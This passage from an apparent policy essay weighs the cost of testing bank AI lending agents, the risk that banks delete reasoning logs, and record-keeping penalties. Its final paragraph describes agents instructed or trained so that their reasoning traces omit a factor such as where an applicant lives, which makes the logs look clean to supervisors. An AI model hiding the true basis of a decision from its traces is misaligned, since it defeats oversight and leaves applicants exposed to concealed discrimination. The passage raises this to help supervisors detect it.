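Companies may object to the cost of this testing. The 200 runs in Marsh's test would cost roughly 20 euros, assuming that her file takes up 10,000 tokens, the agent writes 2,100 more in each run, and the developer charges 5 euros per million tokens read and 25 per million written. At that rate, a bank that refuses 100,000 people a year would spend about 2 million euros to test every refusal, or about 20,000 to test 1,000 of them. Staff would also need time to build the test, choose the changes and check the results, which could easily cost more than the runs.

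A bank can therefore test everyone who complains and a random sample of the rest. It can limit detailed records in the same way. *From Agent Traces to Trust* notes that a record of each whole run is enough for a coarse audit, while records that trace individual tokens require the most resources. The bank can also consider whether an agent's decisions can be reversed when deciding how much to test it. Morrison Foerster lists reversibility among the risk factors in the OCC's framework.

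The more serious objection is that this standard would discourage companies from keeping reasoning logs. If the logs can hurt a bank but rarely help it, the bank's lawyers may advise deleting them. The lawyers have some reason to worry. According to American Banker, a report by Gallagher Re and MIT found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025.

The standard doesn't depend on the reasoning log, so a bank that deletes its traces still has to keep the records needed to run the test. The supervisor would lose only some leads, including the occasional mention that raises the chance to 96 percent.

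Penalties for failing to keep records can protect the records that matter most. Polygraf AI's *AI Audit Trails* cites 16 firms that paid $81 million, an average of about $5 million each, in a single Securities and Exchange Commission action for failing to preserve required records. The Commission did not have to prove what the missing messages contained. Such penalties work only for records the law clearly requires, and none of the laws in the table clearly requires reasoning traces.

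Supervisors would do better to reward companies that keep and use traces. If a bank finds a suspicious sentence in a trace, tests it, corrects the agent and reports the problem, the supervisor should treat that bank better than one that never looked. The Justice Department's memorandum similarly gives credit for early detection, and in the department's announcement, the official Stephen Weiss encouraged companies to "welcome independent testing". Requiring a test before assigning blame would also help, because a bank has less to fear from keeping a trace if one stray sentence isn't enough to find it at fault.

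A bank could also keep every log but instruct its agent never to mention where an applicant lives. This would be worse than deleting the logs, because the supervisor would receive thousands of files that look clean. Before giving any weight to the absence of a factor from the logs, the supervisor should ask for the agent's instructions, find out whether anyone trained the model based on how its reasoning traces looked, and have the bank measure the disclosure rate again whenever the instructions or training change.
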